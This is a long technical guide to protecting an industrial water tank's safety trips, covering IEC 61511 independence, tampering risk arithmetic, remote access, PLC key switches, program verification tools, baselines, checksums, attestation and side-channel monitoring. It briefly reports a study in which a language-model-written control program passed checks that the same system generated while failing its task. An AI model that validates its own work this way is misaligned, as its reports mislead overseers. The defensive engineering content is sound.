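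An overflow pipe would suit the tank if it could carry more than one cubic metre a minute to a drain. Water might go to waste, but the floor would stay dry even if every electrical device failed. A chemical plant may have nowhere safe to send what a relief valve releases. A relief valve also cannot correct a wrong dose of disinfectant in drinking water. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount might be better for that. According to the introduction to the current text of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2017), an inherently safe process is usually the best protection.

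Switches and relays work well for a single limit like the tank's, but less well when the right action depends on what the plant is doing. Marszal gives the example of a trip that stops a pump when its flow is too low. A stationary pump has no flow, so the trip would also keep it from starting unless the designer added a temporary bypass that ended automatically. A safety controller can do this in a few lines of code, while relays need a timer and more wiring. A furnace with dozens of such conditions would need a large relay panel that few people could maintain.

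Some devices that look hardwired contain a microprocessor. A modern motor relay, for example, may let an engineer change its limits over the network. If it does, it needs a mark in the third step of the review. "None" in the last column refers only to remote attacks. Somebody at the tank could tie the float down or block the overflow pipe, so these devices still need locks, seals and inspections.

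### How much independence IEC 61511 requires

Most free copies of IEC 61511 are of the 2003 edition. The IEC published a second edition in 2016, amended it in 2017, and still lists it in its catalogue (IEC, 2026). This edition added a security risk assessment and expanded the rules on counting basic control as protection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it as its benchmark for safety instrumented systems, according to Purewal (2017).

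The security assessment has to identify the devices in scope, the threats to them, the possible consequences and any further risk reduction the plant needs. It must cover design, operation and maintenance as well as attacks on a running plant. The owner is usually the right party to do it, because a supplier does not know what its controller could damage at a particular site.

The standard requires a safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate from basic control, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Marszal, a member of the US committee that works on the standard, calls this backpedalling in the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*. The two systems may exchange data, and they may share a sensor or valve if the owner can show that a failure in basic control would not disable the trip.

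The standard's factor-of-ten limit applies to each protection layer in the basic control system. The plant may count up to two such layers in any one scenario, or only one if a fault in basic control caused the problem. Marszal considers two layers independent enough if they share only the controller's processor and have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices.

The tank falls well short of this. If an operator leaves the pump in manual, the plant should count either the 80% alarm or the 90% trip, but not both, because they use the same level sensor. Counting both would give a combined factor of 100. If the sensor sticks at 65%, the plant can count neither, as with the forgotten forced value, leaving only the float switch.

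Engineers call a single event that disables several protections a common-cause failure. The standard requires an assessment of these failures and gives examples, such as material that can plug both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors, or one switch that can bypass several trips at once. A standby controller that takes over when the main one fails does not count as independent, because the two share components and the standby takes over only if the fault is detected. The standby would not help against tampering if it ran a copy of the same altered program.

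The tank also has a common-cause problem, because the PLC and the float switch stop the pump through the same contactor. If its contacts weld together, neither device can cut the power. A second contactor in series, controlled only by the float switch, would fix this.

The operator's stop button also needs to work independently of the safety controller. The standard requires this for manual shutdown, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025).

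### The dispute over integrated systems

Because the standard leaves room for judgement, engineers disagree about how closely safety and basic control systems should be connected. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, describes the range of designs. In an air-gapped plant, the two systems have separate controllers, networks, workstations and programming software, often from different suppliers. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between them. In an integrated plant, the separate controllers share a network, and sometimes a workstation. A common system runs both functions in one controller. The association found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread but single-controller systems were still rare.

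Supporters of integration point to cost and convenience. De Salis explains that making one type of controller is cheaper than making two, and that a plant needs fewer spare parts, though he doubts that the savings hold up under close examination. Supporters also argue that owners of air-gapped plants tend to assume that equipment from different suppliers will not fail in the same way, while a supplier of an integrated system has to address that risk explicitly. The supplier typically does so by building different hardware and software into the two halves, and an outside body certifies the result. The 61508 Association adds that some common systems detect a larger share of their own faults.

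One reason to separate safety logic from basic control is that engineers modify basic control far more often, and separate equipment lets them do so without affecting the trips. Separate systems are also easier to test and assess. Marszal sees virtually no reason to combine the two in one controller, because the whole system would then have to meet the safety standard. Staff would need formal approval every time they changed a setpoint, which he thinks would make most plants impossible to run.

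Tampering strengthens the argument for separation. The 61508 Association accepts that cyber risk grows with integration. De Salis argues that multiple safeguards must be of different kinds, because a technique that defeats one will defeat others like it. The built-in differences that suppliers certify protect well against a faulty chip, but they do little against someone with an engineer's password and the programming software for both halves of an integrated system.

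As Triton showed, a separate safety controller is not enough if an intruder can reach the workstation that programs it. Even a well-separated safety system usually accepts bypass and reset commands from the basic control system. An attacker who controls the operator display might send a bypass without changing the safety program, unless the design also requires someone to turn a physical switch.

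When comparing two designs, an owner should ask which people, passwords and workstations can change both the process control logic and the safety trips. An integrated system with a dedicated safety workstation, kept disconnected when not in use, could be safer than two separate systems that a contractor programs from the same laptop. For the worst hazards, a separate safety system is still the better choice, backed by a mechanical or hardwired safeguard where practical.

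### Estimating the effect of tampering

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much protection a hardwired safeguard can add. Suppose the tank's owner has moved the 90% trip from the PLC to a separate safety controller with its own level sensor and contactor, and given the float switch the second contactor described above.

Dangerous hidden failures of the new trip occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, and a technician tests it every year. A failure can begin at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The average PFD, which ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines over the interval between proof tests, is the fraction of that time for which the trip would not work:

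PFD ≈ 0.01 per year × 1 year / 2 = 0.005

This puts the trip in SIL 2. An official calculation would stop here, but tampering also leaves a trip out of action until somebody notices. Suppose it happens once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and goes unnoticed for six months, which is the average delay if only a yearly test with real water would reveal it:

Addition from tampering = 0.05 per year × 0.5 years = 0.025

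The total is now 0.03, which lowers the trip to SIL 1. Tampering contributes 0.025 of that, five times as much as all the hardware failures combined. Marszal attributes most of the random failure probability to sensors and final devices, so owners have good reason to spend money there, but a better sensor would not reduce the contribution from tampering.

Even the six-month figure holds only if somebody follows up on the test results. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2022) describes a tank where a test led investigators to conclude that nobody had ever installed the interlock's logic. Earlier testers had marked similar corrections on the procedure, but nobody had updated it or looked into the problem.

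Faster detection appears to help a lot. If the plant compared the running program with its baseline every day and found the change within one day, the addition would be 0.05 × 1/365, or about 0.00014. The total would be about 0.0051, which would put the trip back in SIL 2.

That result holds only if the tampering and the overfill are unrelated. PFD applies when demands on the protection occur by chance. An attacker who has disabled the trip and can also reach the PLC can start the pump immediately. With the outlet closed, the tank overflows from 70% full in 30 minutes. A check that finds the altered program the next morning is too late to prevent this.

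The table shows the difference, assuming that an accident such as a pump left in manual would take the level past 90% once every two years.

| Situation | Calculation | Overflows per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental overfill, random failures only, no float switch | 0.5 × 0.005 | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| Accidental overfill, tampering unnoticed for six months, no float switch | 0.5 × 0.03 | 0.015 | 67 years |
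| Accidental overfill, tampering found within a day, no float switch | 0.5 × 0.0051 | 0.0026 | 390 years |
| Attacker disables the trip and causes the overfill, no float switch | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Attacker does the same, float switch with a PFD of 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The last two rows assume that everyone who tampers with the trip also tries to flood the tank. If only one in five did, the tank without a float switch would still overflow once every 100 years from attacks, four times as often as from random failures.

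Nobody knows how often a particular plant will be attacked. De Salis considers the data too thin for anything but a qualitative assessment, and Leveson and Turner warn against trusting risk figures that leave out whatever is hard to measure. The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable than either figure alone, because a float switch with a PFD of 0.02 cuts overflows from remote attacks by a factor of 50 whether those attacks come every two years or every 200.

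The owner can improve that factor without knowing anything about attackers. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.02 corresponds to 0.04 hidden failures a year. If a technician lifted the float every six months instead, its PFD would fall to 0.01, and an attacker would flood the tank about once in 2,000 years.

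## Restricting who and what can change the logic

The float switch limits the harm an altered program can do to the tank, but it does not prevent the alteration. An unapproved change usually has to get past several barriers before it reaches a PLC, starting at the edge of the plant's network and ending at a switch on the controller's front panel.

### Internet exposure and remote access

In AA26-097A, the FBI and its partner agencies list disconnecting PLCs from the public internet as the first immediate step. This removes the route that attackers used in nearly all the 2026 cases. It needs little equipment, but contractors who monitor or repair the plant remotely lose their access. The agencies advise owners to talk to these contractors directly, because some may not know about the attacks.

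A cellular modem at a remote pump station can also connect a PLC to the internet without the owner realising. In one reported case, the attackers installed remote-access software on the victim's modems. The agencies recommend strong authentication, regular updates and logs that someone reviews, and suggest using a private network from the mobile operator.

A PLC with no direct internet connection may still be reachable from the internet through other networks. The Triton attackers crossed the company's office and control networks before they reached the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

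Plants that need outside help at short notice can route each contractor's connection through a gateway. The gateway opens a session to the PLC only after the contractor logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This works even if the PLC is too old to support a second factor itself. Rockwell Automation's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* contrasts this with an always-on VPN, an encrypted tunnel that can give one machine's supplier a direct path into the whole factory network.

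The gateway controls who connects, but it does not stop a contractor from downloading last year's project file. Staff also have to patch it and delete accounts when contractors leave. The plant also needs a way to cut the connection in an emergency. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with partner agencies, includes an isolation plan as one of its eight principles.

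### Network rules that block program changes

Inside the plant, a firewall can limit communication with the tank's PLC to the operator display and the engineering workstation, the only machines that need it. A firewall that understands industrial protocols can also allow requests to read the level while blocking downloads and mode changes. An intruder who took over the operator display could then monitor the tank but not replace the PLC's program.

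Firewall rules for individual values are harder to write. The display has to send some commands, such as the one that puts the pump in manual. A message that changes the trip limit may differ from that command only in the memory location it writes to. The firewall needs a list of the values each machine may write, and somebody has to update it whenever engineers rearrange the program.

With many industrial protocols, the firewall also cannot verify who sent a message. According to a CISA finding published in February 2026 and quoted by MeriTalk, many operators still use protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, so an attacker can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. Secure versions have existed for over two decades, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that cost and fear of outages discourage plants from adopting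 them. Some plants keep the old protocol and add gateways that authenticate traffic between parts of the network, but messages beyond the gateways remain unprotected.

The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for safety systems that only need to send data out. No commands can come back in through the gateway, including legitimate ones from staff, such as a remote reset.

### Accounts and access levels

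Many controllers can also limit what each user may do. Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for Use Control* describes accounts that let an owner decide who may download a program, change the controller's mode or update its firmware. The owner could let the tank's operators start the pump but allow only two engineers to download programs.

It matters where the system checks these permissions, because the attackers in AA26-097A ran their own copies of the manufacturers' programming software. In Rockwell's system, the programming software applies the permissions, but an owner can also bind a controller to a specific security server. A copy of the software set up elsewhere should then be unable to access the controller.

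Rockwell also lets an engineer specify, for each stored value, whether outside programs such as the operator display can change it and whether the controller's own logic can. Neither should be able to change the tank's 90% limit.

Accounts cannot stop an insider who has the right permissions, or an intruder who takes over a workstation while an engineer is logged in. They also need constant upkeep because engineers leave, workers on a shift share passwords, and new devices arrive with default passwords, which the FBI and its partners tell owners to replace.

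### Signed programs and firmware

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. A controller that checks signatures can reject a program or firmware that was altered after signing, even if the sender has a valid password. Secure boot checks signatures when a device starts, and *Distributed Just Ahead Of Time Verification of Cyber Physical Critical Infrastructures* suggests secure boot for PLC firmware.

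A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the trip logic in the file may still be wrong. If the signing key is stored on the engineering workstation, an intruder there can sign an altered program as easily as an engineer can. Keeping the key on a separate device held by a second person would be safer, although overnight repairs would then have to wait for that person.

A check at start-up also misses later changes, such as those Triton made to firmware in the controllers' running memory. Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions were still in use. Plants often put off such updates because they have to wait for a planned shutdown.

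### The mode switch

The last barrier on many PLCs is a key switch on the front panel. Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* describes three positions. In RUN, the controller blocks online edits, program downloads and firmware updates. In PROG, it allows them but does not run the program. In REM (remote), an engineer can change the mode from the programming software and edit the program while it controls the plant. REM is convenient, but Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* describes it as the most vulnerable position.

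Key-switch positions with similar names can work differently on other makes of controller. On a Triconex safety controller, REMOTE blocks downloads but still lets outside computers write the program's variables. If the trip limit were one of those variables, somebody could raise it from 90% to 100% without downloading anything. Rockwell Automation warns that even RUN does not prevent changes to the controller's security policy.

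The protection also depends on whether circuitry or firmware enforces the switch's setting. Rob Hulsebos of Forescout compares the switch to the light beside a laptop camera, which malicious software can keep off while the camera is on if software controls the light. In some designs, the switch could send an electrical signal that makes the program memory read-only, which would block changes whatever the software did. In others, firmware may read the switch's position and decide whether to accept a download. Altered firmware can ignore that position.

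Dragos concludes that the Triton attack would have failed if the controllers' keys had been in RUN from the start. But according to CISA's *HatMan* (2019), once the attackers had compromised a controller, it accepted their commands regardless of the key's position.

Buyers usually cannot tell which design they have, because manufacturers do not publish it. Finding out might require tracing the circuit board and analysing the firmware. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in 2027, requires safety PLCs to be protected against corruption, and Hulsebos expects it to draw attention back to the switch. Meanwhile, owners can ask the manufacturer in writing, and should assume that software reads the switch if they get no clear answer. MITRE's *OT Mode Switch* notes that some controllers have no physical switch, only a software setting.

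The owner should compare the controller's program with its baseline before anyone turns the key to RUN, because the switch locks in whatever project file the controller holds at that moment. The FBI and its partners added this warning in July 2026. If an attacker had already added a line that kept the tank's `tripped` off, turning the key would protect that line.

The main drawback of a key is that somebody has to go to the controller to turn it. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal describes gas fields where that can take an hour's drive. At one, the gas contains 10 to 20% hydrogen sulphide, at least a thousand times the concentration that is immediately dangerous to life. In his experience, owners of such sites increasingly worry more about sending people out than about cyberattacks, and he points to other protections, such as a separate, secured programming network. Where the PLC is 45 seconds'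 walk from the office, he suggests leaving it in RUN.

People also forget to turn the key back. The FBI recommends formal procedures for changing key positions on safety controllers, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operator display whenever a controller is in PROGRAM. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* adds that staff should remove the key when it is not in use.

### The maintenance interface of a safety system

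A safety controller also needs a workstation, which IEC 61511 calls the maintenance and engineering interface. The standard requires that a failure of this interface cannot stop the safety system from doing its job. According to the standard, meeting this requirement may mean disconnecting the interface during normal operation.

Marszal interprets this strictly. He says on the Kenexis podcast that staff may not leave the workstation plugged in while the plant runs unless the manufacturer guarantees that it cannot introduce a dangerous failure. Many SIL 3 controllers come with this guarantee. The manuals of several well-known SIL 2 controllers forbid a permanent connection, and an ordinary PLC used for safety probably has no guarantee. Marszal finds that plants ignore the rule all the time, and he advises reading the safety manual before buying a controller.

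Even a certified controller may be safer disconnected from its workstation. Certification covers failures of the workstation, but not an intruder who uses a working one to download a bad program. Disconnecting the workstation closes the route the Triton attackers used, but also removes continuous diagnostics and some convenience.

Reconnecting the workstation also creates testing work. In principle, Marszal would disconnect it again after each download and test every safety function, because only a test shows that nothing else changed. That is reasonable for a small controller but difficult for one with a few hundred inputs and outputs. Most plants test only the part they changed. More sophisticated companies first load the program onto a spare controller and feed it simulated inputs.

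The standard also bars operators from using this workstation as their normal display. Marszal once visited a batch plant where operators had to force a contact in the ladder logic to move from one production step to the next. They needed the most powerful access in the plant for routine work, so nobody could have restricted it.

Emerson's *Defense-in-depth Approach Helps Prevent Unauthorized Changes in Safety Logic* (2022) describes a safety system, which the company sells, with several locks in place of the single key. Turning the key only permits an unlock. A user with the right credentials must then send an unlock command from a workstation and specify how long the controller should stay unlocked. Staff can turn the key back immediately, and the controller locks itself when the time runs out. A second device, which relays all messages to the controller, has its own lock. A technician can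 therefore override one input for maintenance while the program stays locked.

This deals well with the forgotten key, which Emerson considers the main weakness of an ordinary switch. But if the key stays in the permissive position, the remaining protection is a login, which an intruder on the workstation might have. Emerson describes the features but reports no tests of them.

### Checking a program before it reaches the PLC

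All these barriers control who can send a program, or when, but none of them examines what the program will do. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) describes a device that checks this. The Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV) sits on the cable between the control network and the PLC. It intercepts every program and passes on only those that satisfy safety properties engineers have written in advance. For the tank, one property could be that the pump is off at the end of any scan in which the level reading is 90% or more.

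TSV groups inputs that send the program down the same path, because a single 32-bit number has over four billion values and trying every possible reading would take far too long. The tank's program compares the level only with 40, 70, 80 and 90, so all readings fall into five ranges. TSV then maps how the program's state, including stored values such as `tripped`, can change from one scan to the next, and searches the map for a state that breaks a property.

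If it finds one, it blocks the download and gives the operators an example. For the altered program that keeps `tripped` off, the example might be a level of 90% with the pump in manual and still running.

The team ran TSV on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and tested it on six programs, including a parcel sorter and a railway interlocking. They added a few lines to a traffic light program so that both directions turned green after one normal cycle. TSV found the violation, and the team could trace it to the exact line. Searching 10 steps ahead took less than three minutes on average. For the traffic lights, searching 14 steps ahead took about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 2 minutes on a desktop.

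An attacker could try to wait until step 15. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a plant could also reject any program that can run that long without repeating itself. TSV cannot defend against forged sensor readings, compromised PLC firmware or an insider on the plant floor. A wrong scaling factor in the PLC's input settings could also go undetected, because the safety property applies to the sensor reading rather than to the water itself. The team also allowed for a physical switch to bypass TSV in an emergency, which would need to be controlled as strictly as any other bypass.

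Later tools have removed some of these limits. *PLCverif* (2022) describes an open-source checker that helps engineers find the cause of a violation. Its developers were extending it from Siemens to Schneider Electric programs. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, looked for malicious logic that stays dormant until a trigger occurs. In the public examples they studied, this logic was inside function blocks, which earlier ladder checkers did not analyse, so those checkers could not distinguish the malicious programs from the harmless ones.

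With the blocks included, their method detected all 30 malicious programs in one public collection. It can also prove that a property holds for any number of scans, so waiting until step 15 would not help an attacker. On 150 malicious programs modelled on a water treatment plant, its less strict setting detected 149 with no false alarms, but it had to approximate some code it could not translate. The stricter setting detected only 75. On a later version of the collection, with harder arithmetic, the less strict setting detected 73 of 150.

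Plants that do not have a program's source code may be able to check the compiled version. Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*, used a tool to find 17 flaws in 22 compiled programs. One program, which filled a water tank, restarted the pump whenever the low-level sensor indicated that the tank needed water, without checking the high-level sensor. A faulty or manipulated low-level sensor could therefore have made the tank overflow. The flaws were ordinary design mistakes, and the tool does not cover the proprietary formats that Siemens and Rockwell use.

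All these tools depend on somebody stating the right properties. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on control logic and defences against them, notes that TSV's properties were written by hand. Generating properties automatically saves work but can repeat a mistake in the program. In *PLCWorld* (2026), a test of control programs written by language models, one program passed checks generated by the same system but could not complete its task. The program and the checks were both based on a misinterpretation of a sensor's feedback. Whoever writes the tank's properties should therefore work from the hazard review, and should not be the person or AI agent that wrote the program.

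### Approving changes and bypasses

Technical barriers depend on a proper process for approving changes. A plant needs a written request for each change, a check of its effect on the hazards, and a reviewer who did not write the change. Urgent repairs need a shorter process. The on-call engineer and the shift supervisor could approve a repair together, with the approval expiring the next working day unless the normal review confirms it.

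Bypasses should expire as well, preferably through a timer in the controller. In the earlier example, a technician forced the tank's level reading to 65% and forgot about it. If the force had ended after 20 minutes, the PLC would have read the true level, 85%, sounded the alarm and stopped the pump ten minutes before the water would have reached the float switch.

IEC 61511 requires that bypasses leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Marszal points out on the Kenexis podcast that alarm specialists dislike this requirement because a device under maintenance then sets off alarms that need no response. The nuisance seems worth accepting for a short bypass, since the alarm may be the only remaining warning.

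### An approved change to the tank's trip

Suppose the utility regularly fills the tank by hand to 89% before closing its supply main for maintenance. Waves on the surface keep tripping the pump, so an engineer asks to raise the trip limit from 90% to 93%. In the request, the engineer gives the reason, both limits and the version of the program to be changed.

The hazard check compares the new limit with the float switch at 95%. The level sensor can read up to 2 percentage points low, which delays the trip.

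| Trip limit | Minutes from alarm to trip | Minutes from trip to float switch | The same, with the sensor reading 2 points low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 92% | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 93% | 13 | 2 | 0 |

At 93%, the trip and the float switch could act at the same time. The float switch would still prevent an overflow, but when it stopped the pump, staff could no longer conclude that the trip had failed. The team approves 92% instead.

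A second engineer then compares the edited program with the baseline and confirms that only the trip limit differs. She also looks for other places that mention 90%, such as the operator display and the proof-test procedure. If the plant used a device like TSV, the device would reject the approved program because the pump could now run at 91%. Somebody would have to update the property at the device itself, so nobody could raise the limit from the workstation alone.

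On the day of the change, the engineers check that the PLC is still running the baseline, in case somebody has changed the program since the request. They turn the key to PROG, which stops the pump, and download the new program. After checking that the PLC holds the approved version, they turn the key to RUN, remove it and disconnect the workstation.

Next they test the trip without bringing water near the rim. A bypass built into the program replaces the level reading with a test value, but only in the trip line, so the normal stop and the alarm still use the real sensor. In manual, the pump should keep running at a test value of 91% and stop at 92%.

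The water starts at 60%, so even if the pump ran throughout, the water would take 35 minutes to reach the float switch. The engineers set the bypass to expire after 20 minutes, when the water could be no higher than 80% and the trip would start using the real level again.

A simulated level cannot reveal a badly scaled sensor, so the last test uses real water. The engineers return the tank to 60%, close the outlet and run the pump in manual while somebody watches at the tank. The alarm should sound after about 20 minutes, and the pump should stop after about 32. A stop at 30 minutes would suggest that the old limit is still in force. A stop at 35 would suggest that the trip has failed and the float switch has stopped the pump. If the test succeeds, the engineers store the new program as the baseline and close the request.

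## Detecting a changed program and restoring a sound one

Some unapproved changes will get past every barrier, so a plant also needs to check what its PLCs are running. The basic method is to read the program out of the PLC, compare it with the baseline and investigate every difference. This works well if the baseline is complete and the PLC returns the program it is actually running, but an owner can't assume either.

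### Making a baseline

If an owner saves the PLC's current program as the baseline, that baseline may include changes made by an earlier attacker. This could easily happen with the Unitronics devices, some of which still held malicious logic in 2026. An engineer should review the program against the hazard study and test every trip and alarm before anyone stores the copy.

The baseline has to cover more than the program text. For the tank, with its original trip limit of 90%, it would include:

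- the program, with the logic inside every reusable block
- the limits and timers
- the sensor scaling and the input/output configuration
- what the pump output does when the program stops
- the firmware version
- the list of forced values, which should be empty

The FBI and its partner agencies advise owners to keep backups offline and to secure the removable media that hold them. A drive left plugged into the workstation isn't offline, and an intruder there could alter both the baseline and the PLC. Engineers also have to replace the baseline after every approved change. If they forget, each later comparison will show the same harmless difference, and staff who are used to seeing it may overlook a new one.

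### Comparing the running program with the baseline

In July 2026 the FBI and its partners told owners to use the manufacturers' integrity-checking tools and to compare by eye the running program with known good logic. They specifically mentioned reusable blocks, where an edit is easy to miss, and the input/output configuration.

*On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2017) describes a server that stores an approved copy of each PLC's program by serial number. A tool compares this copy with the program on the PLC and shows an engineer any differences. If the engineer sees no attack and the PLC's version is newer, that version can become the approved copy once someone authorises it. If the PLC's version is older, the server's copy replaces it. Rockwell sells a similar product, FactoryTalk AssetCentre, which the paper criticises for needing a lot of other software.

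The rule about newer versions is risky because an attacker's program is also newer. An engineer who missed one line could make the altered program the baseline. It would be safer to accept a difference only if it matches an approved change request, however new the program is.

The comparison has to ignore the tank's level reading and the `filling` variable, which change as the tank operates, but it must still check the 90% limit, which may be stored in the same area of memory. An engineer therefore has to sort the stored values once into those that the process changes and those that only an approved request may change. This is tedious on a large plant, but the attackers who practised on Siemens PLCs in 2026 were writing to these same memory areas.

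The earlier estimate showed that a daily comparison is worth the effort. For each difference, someone should find the request that explains it or open an incident. If they think a contractor probably made the change, they should call the contractor to check.

### Checksums, hashes and change values

A checksum condenses a file into a short number, so an engineer can compare two files by comparing two numbers. Adding the tank's four limits gives a crude checksum of 40 + 70 + 80 + 90 = 280. If somebody raises the trip limit to 100%, the total becomes 290 and the engineer can see that something has changed. But if they also lower the pump's start level to 30%, the total is 280 again. Real checksums are much better, but somebody may still be able to construct a different file with the same checksum. A good cryptographic hash makes that impractical.

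Neither number shows what changed. They are useful for a quick, frequent check, and a full comparison can follow when the numbers disagree.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 recommendations for PLC programmers, includes checks of this kind. Inst Tools' *#5 PLC Best Practices* (2021) explains how to do them. PLC processors generally lack the power to calculate hashes while running, and doing so might crash them, so the engineering software can calculate them instead, for example once a day. ISA notes that because hashes are difficult to use, people have an easy excuse to skip integrity checks on PLCs altogether.

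Some PLCs provide their own checksum. According to Inst Tools, a function block on a Siemens S7-1500 reads the current checksum, and a short script compares it with the one recorded when the owner accepted the system. On a Rockwell ControlLogix, the owner selects which kinds of change to monitor, and the controller updates a value whenever one occurs. The program can copy this value to the operator display, where a change in the value sets off an alarm.

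The weakness of both examples is that the check runs inside the program it is checking. Whoever replaces the program can leave the check out. It is better to let a separate computer, with permission only to read, collect the values and raise the alarm. For the tank, that computer could run these checks:

```
once a minute, on a separate computer:
    if the PLC is not in RUN:                 alarm "PLC not in RUN"
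    if the checksum is not the approved one:  alarm "program changed"
    if the trip limit is not 90:              alarm "trip limit changed"
    if the trip delay is over 5 seconds:      alarm "trip delay too long"
```

The first line follows another recommendation in *Secure PLC Coding Practices*, to alert operators whenever a PLC leaves RUN. A PLC that has stopped running its program cannot reliably send that alert itself. The third and fourth lines are included because a checksum may not cover stored values. The last line adapts a recommendation that Automation World's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* summarises as checking timers and counters for "reasonableness". This check would catch the 20-minute trip delay from the earlier example and an engineer's mistake of typing 50 seconds instead of 5.

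### Noticing downloads and mode changes

A network sensor can detect a change as it happens by checking a copy of the plant's traffic for messages that download a program or change a controller's mode. The FBI and its partners recommend monitoring for such messages, as well as for unusual logins and unexpected protocols to or from the internet.

Such alerts are easy to judge because engineers rarely change a program that works. If the tank's program changes twice a year, any other download warrants a phone call, even at night. The plant should also investigate an unfamiliar machine that connects to a PLC, even if it only reads data, because it may be running one of the disguised scripts described earlier.

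The sensor will miss a laptop plugged directly into the PLC and may be unable to read encrypted messages. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a system that checks every network message at the controller before the control logic receives it. With either method, plant staff learn that somebody sent a program but still have to find out whether it is sound.

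### When the PLC or workstation reports the old program

All these comparisons rely on data from the PLC and the workstation, and either can return false data, as workstations infected with Stuxnet did. A match is good evidence that no careless contractor or ordinary intruder has changed the program, but it is weaker evidence against tampering by an attacker who expected the check.

The cheapest remedy is a separate reading device, such as a laptop that staff use only for reading PLCs and keep off every other network. It avoids relying on a compromised workstation and provides a useful second check when the workstation shows nothing wrong. It cannot detect firmware that returns the same false data to every device that reads the PLC.

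In remote attestation, a trusted component in the PLC measures the software and sends the result to another computer, with cryptographic proof of which device sent it and when. The other computer compares the result with the approved value. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that some schemes need a special security chip, while others need access to firmware that manufacturers may be unwilling to give.

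In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computing time that attestation needs. They want it to use signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, because PLCs stay in service for decades. Such signatures are slow, and in an earlier study of OpenPLC, an open-source controller, signing took 88 to 99% of the time for each exchange. In the new design, each PLC attaches a quickly computed authentication code to its reports, and the computer that collects the reports signs a whole batch at a time.

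The team tested this on seven Raspberry Pi 5 boards, five of them acting as PLCs, and tried 27 kinds of attack on the protocol. Batching cut the collecting computer's workload by a factor of 90, or 878 if it also had to save its records securely to storage. With 10,000 registered devices, each report took 6.18 microseconds to handle. If every device reported once a second, the reports would take about 62 milliseconds of processing each second, so the collecting computer should handle this load easily. However, a longer interval between signatures means a missing report can go unnoticed for longer.

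The overhead therefore looks manageable, but trusting the measurement is harder. Das and colleagues assume that the attacker has not taken over the component that measures the software, and they exclude changes made in memory after the measurement. Their protocol does not guarantee that the reported state is correct. If altered firmware controlled the measuring component, the tank's PLC could send the approved value on time and with a valid code while running different software.

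Another approach is to judge a PLC by its behaviour. *SRLR* (2025) recovers the control logic from what the PLC does, so it can detect even occasional deviations, whether the program or the firmware caused them. It assumes that the sensor readings are genuine.

### Measuring emissions

A processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals whose pattern depends on the instructions it is running. A monitor with a probe beside the chip can compare this pattern with recordings of the approved program. The check does not rely on data reported by the PLC, so false reports from the PLC do not affect it.

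Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems*, tested side-channel detection on a Siemens S7-317 running a small program that kept a water level between two limits. They made two altered versions that took about as long to run as the original. One reversed the low-level test, and the other raised the high limit from 10 to 12 on a scale that ran to 15.

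Their best statistical method distinguished the reversed test from the original every time. It did worse on the changed limit. When set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it rejected 13% of genuine runs and accepted 13% of altered ones (an equal error rate of 13%). Simpler methods did no better than chance. This weakness matters because raising a limit is one of the easiest ways to disable a trip. An ordinary comparison of stored values is good at finding changed limits, as long as the PLC reports them accurately.

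Han, Etigowni and colleagues (2017), in *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!*, tested the Zeus system on a Rockwell CompactLogix, one of a family of PLCs that attackers targeted in 2026. They picked up the PLC's electromagnetic emissions with a studio microphone that had its sound capsule removed, held a millimetre from a chip. They recorded 100 runs of every possible path through each of ten programs and trained a neural network on the recordings. Zeus then separated legitimate from malicious runs with 98.9% accuracy, analysing each recording within tens of milliseconds. The emissions also had recognisable patterns while the PLC was loading a program or restarting.

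Even a very accurate monitor could raise too many false alarms. At 100 milliseconds a scan, the tank's PLC completes 864,000 scans a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged one legitimate scan in a thousand, it would raise 864 false alarms a day, so it would have to wait for several suspicious scans before alerting anyone.

Zeus also learns what is legitimate from the programs sent to the PLC, and Han and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the connection that carries them. In the 2026 attacks, the altered program arrived as a normal download. To detect such a change, a plant would need to train the monitor on the baseline instead and treat any loading pattern without an approved request as an alarm.

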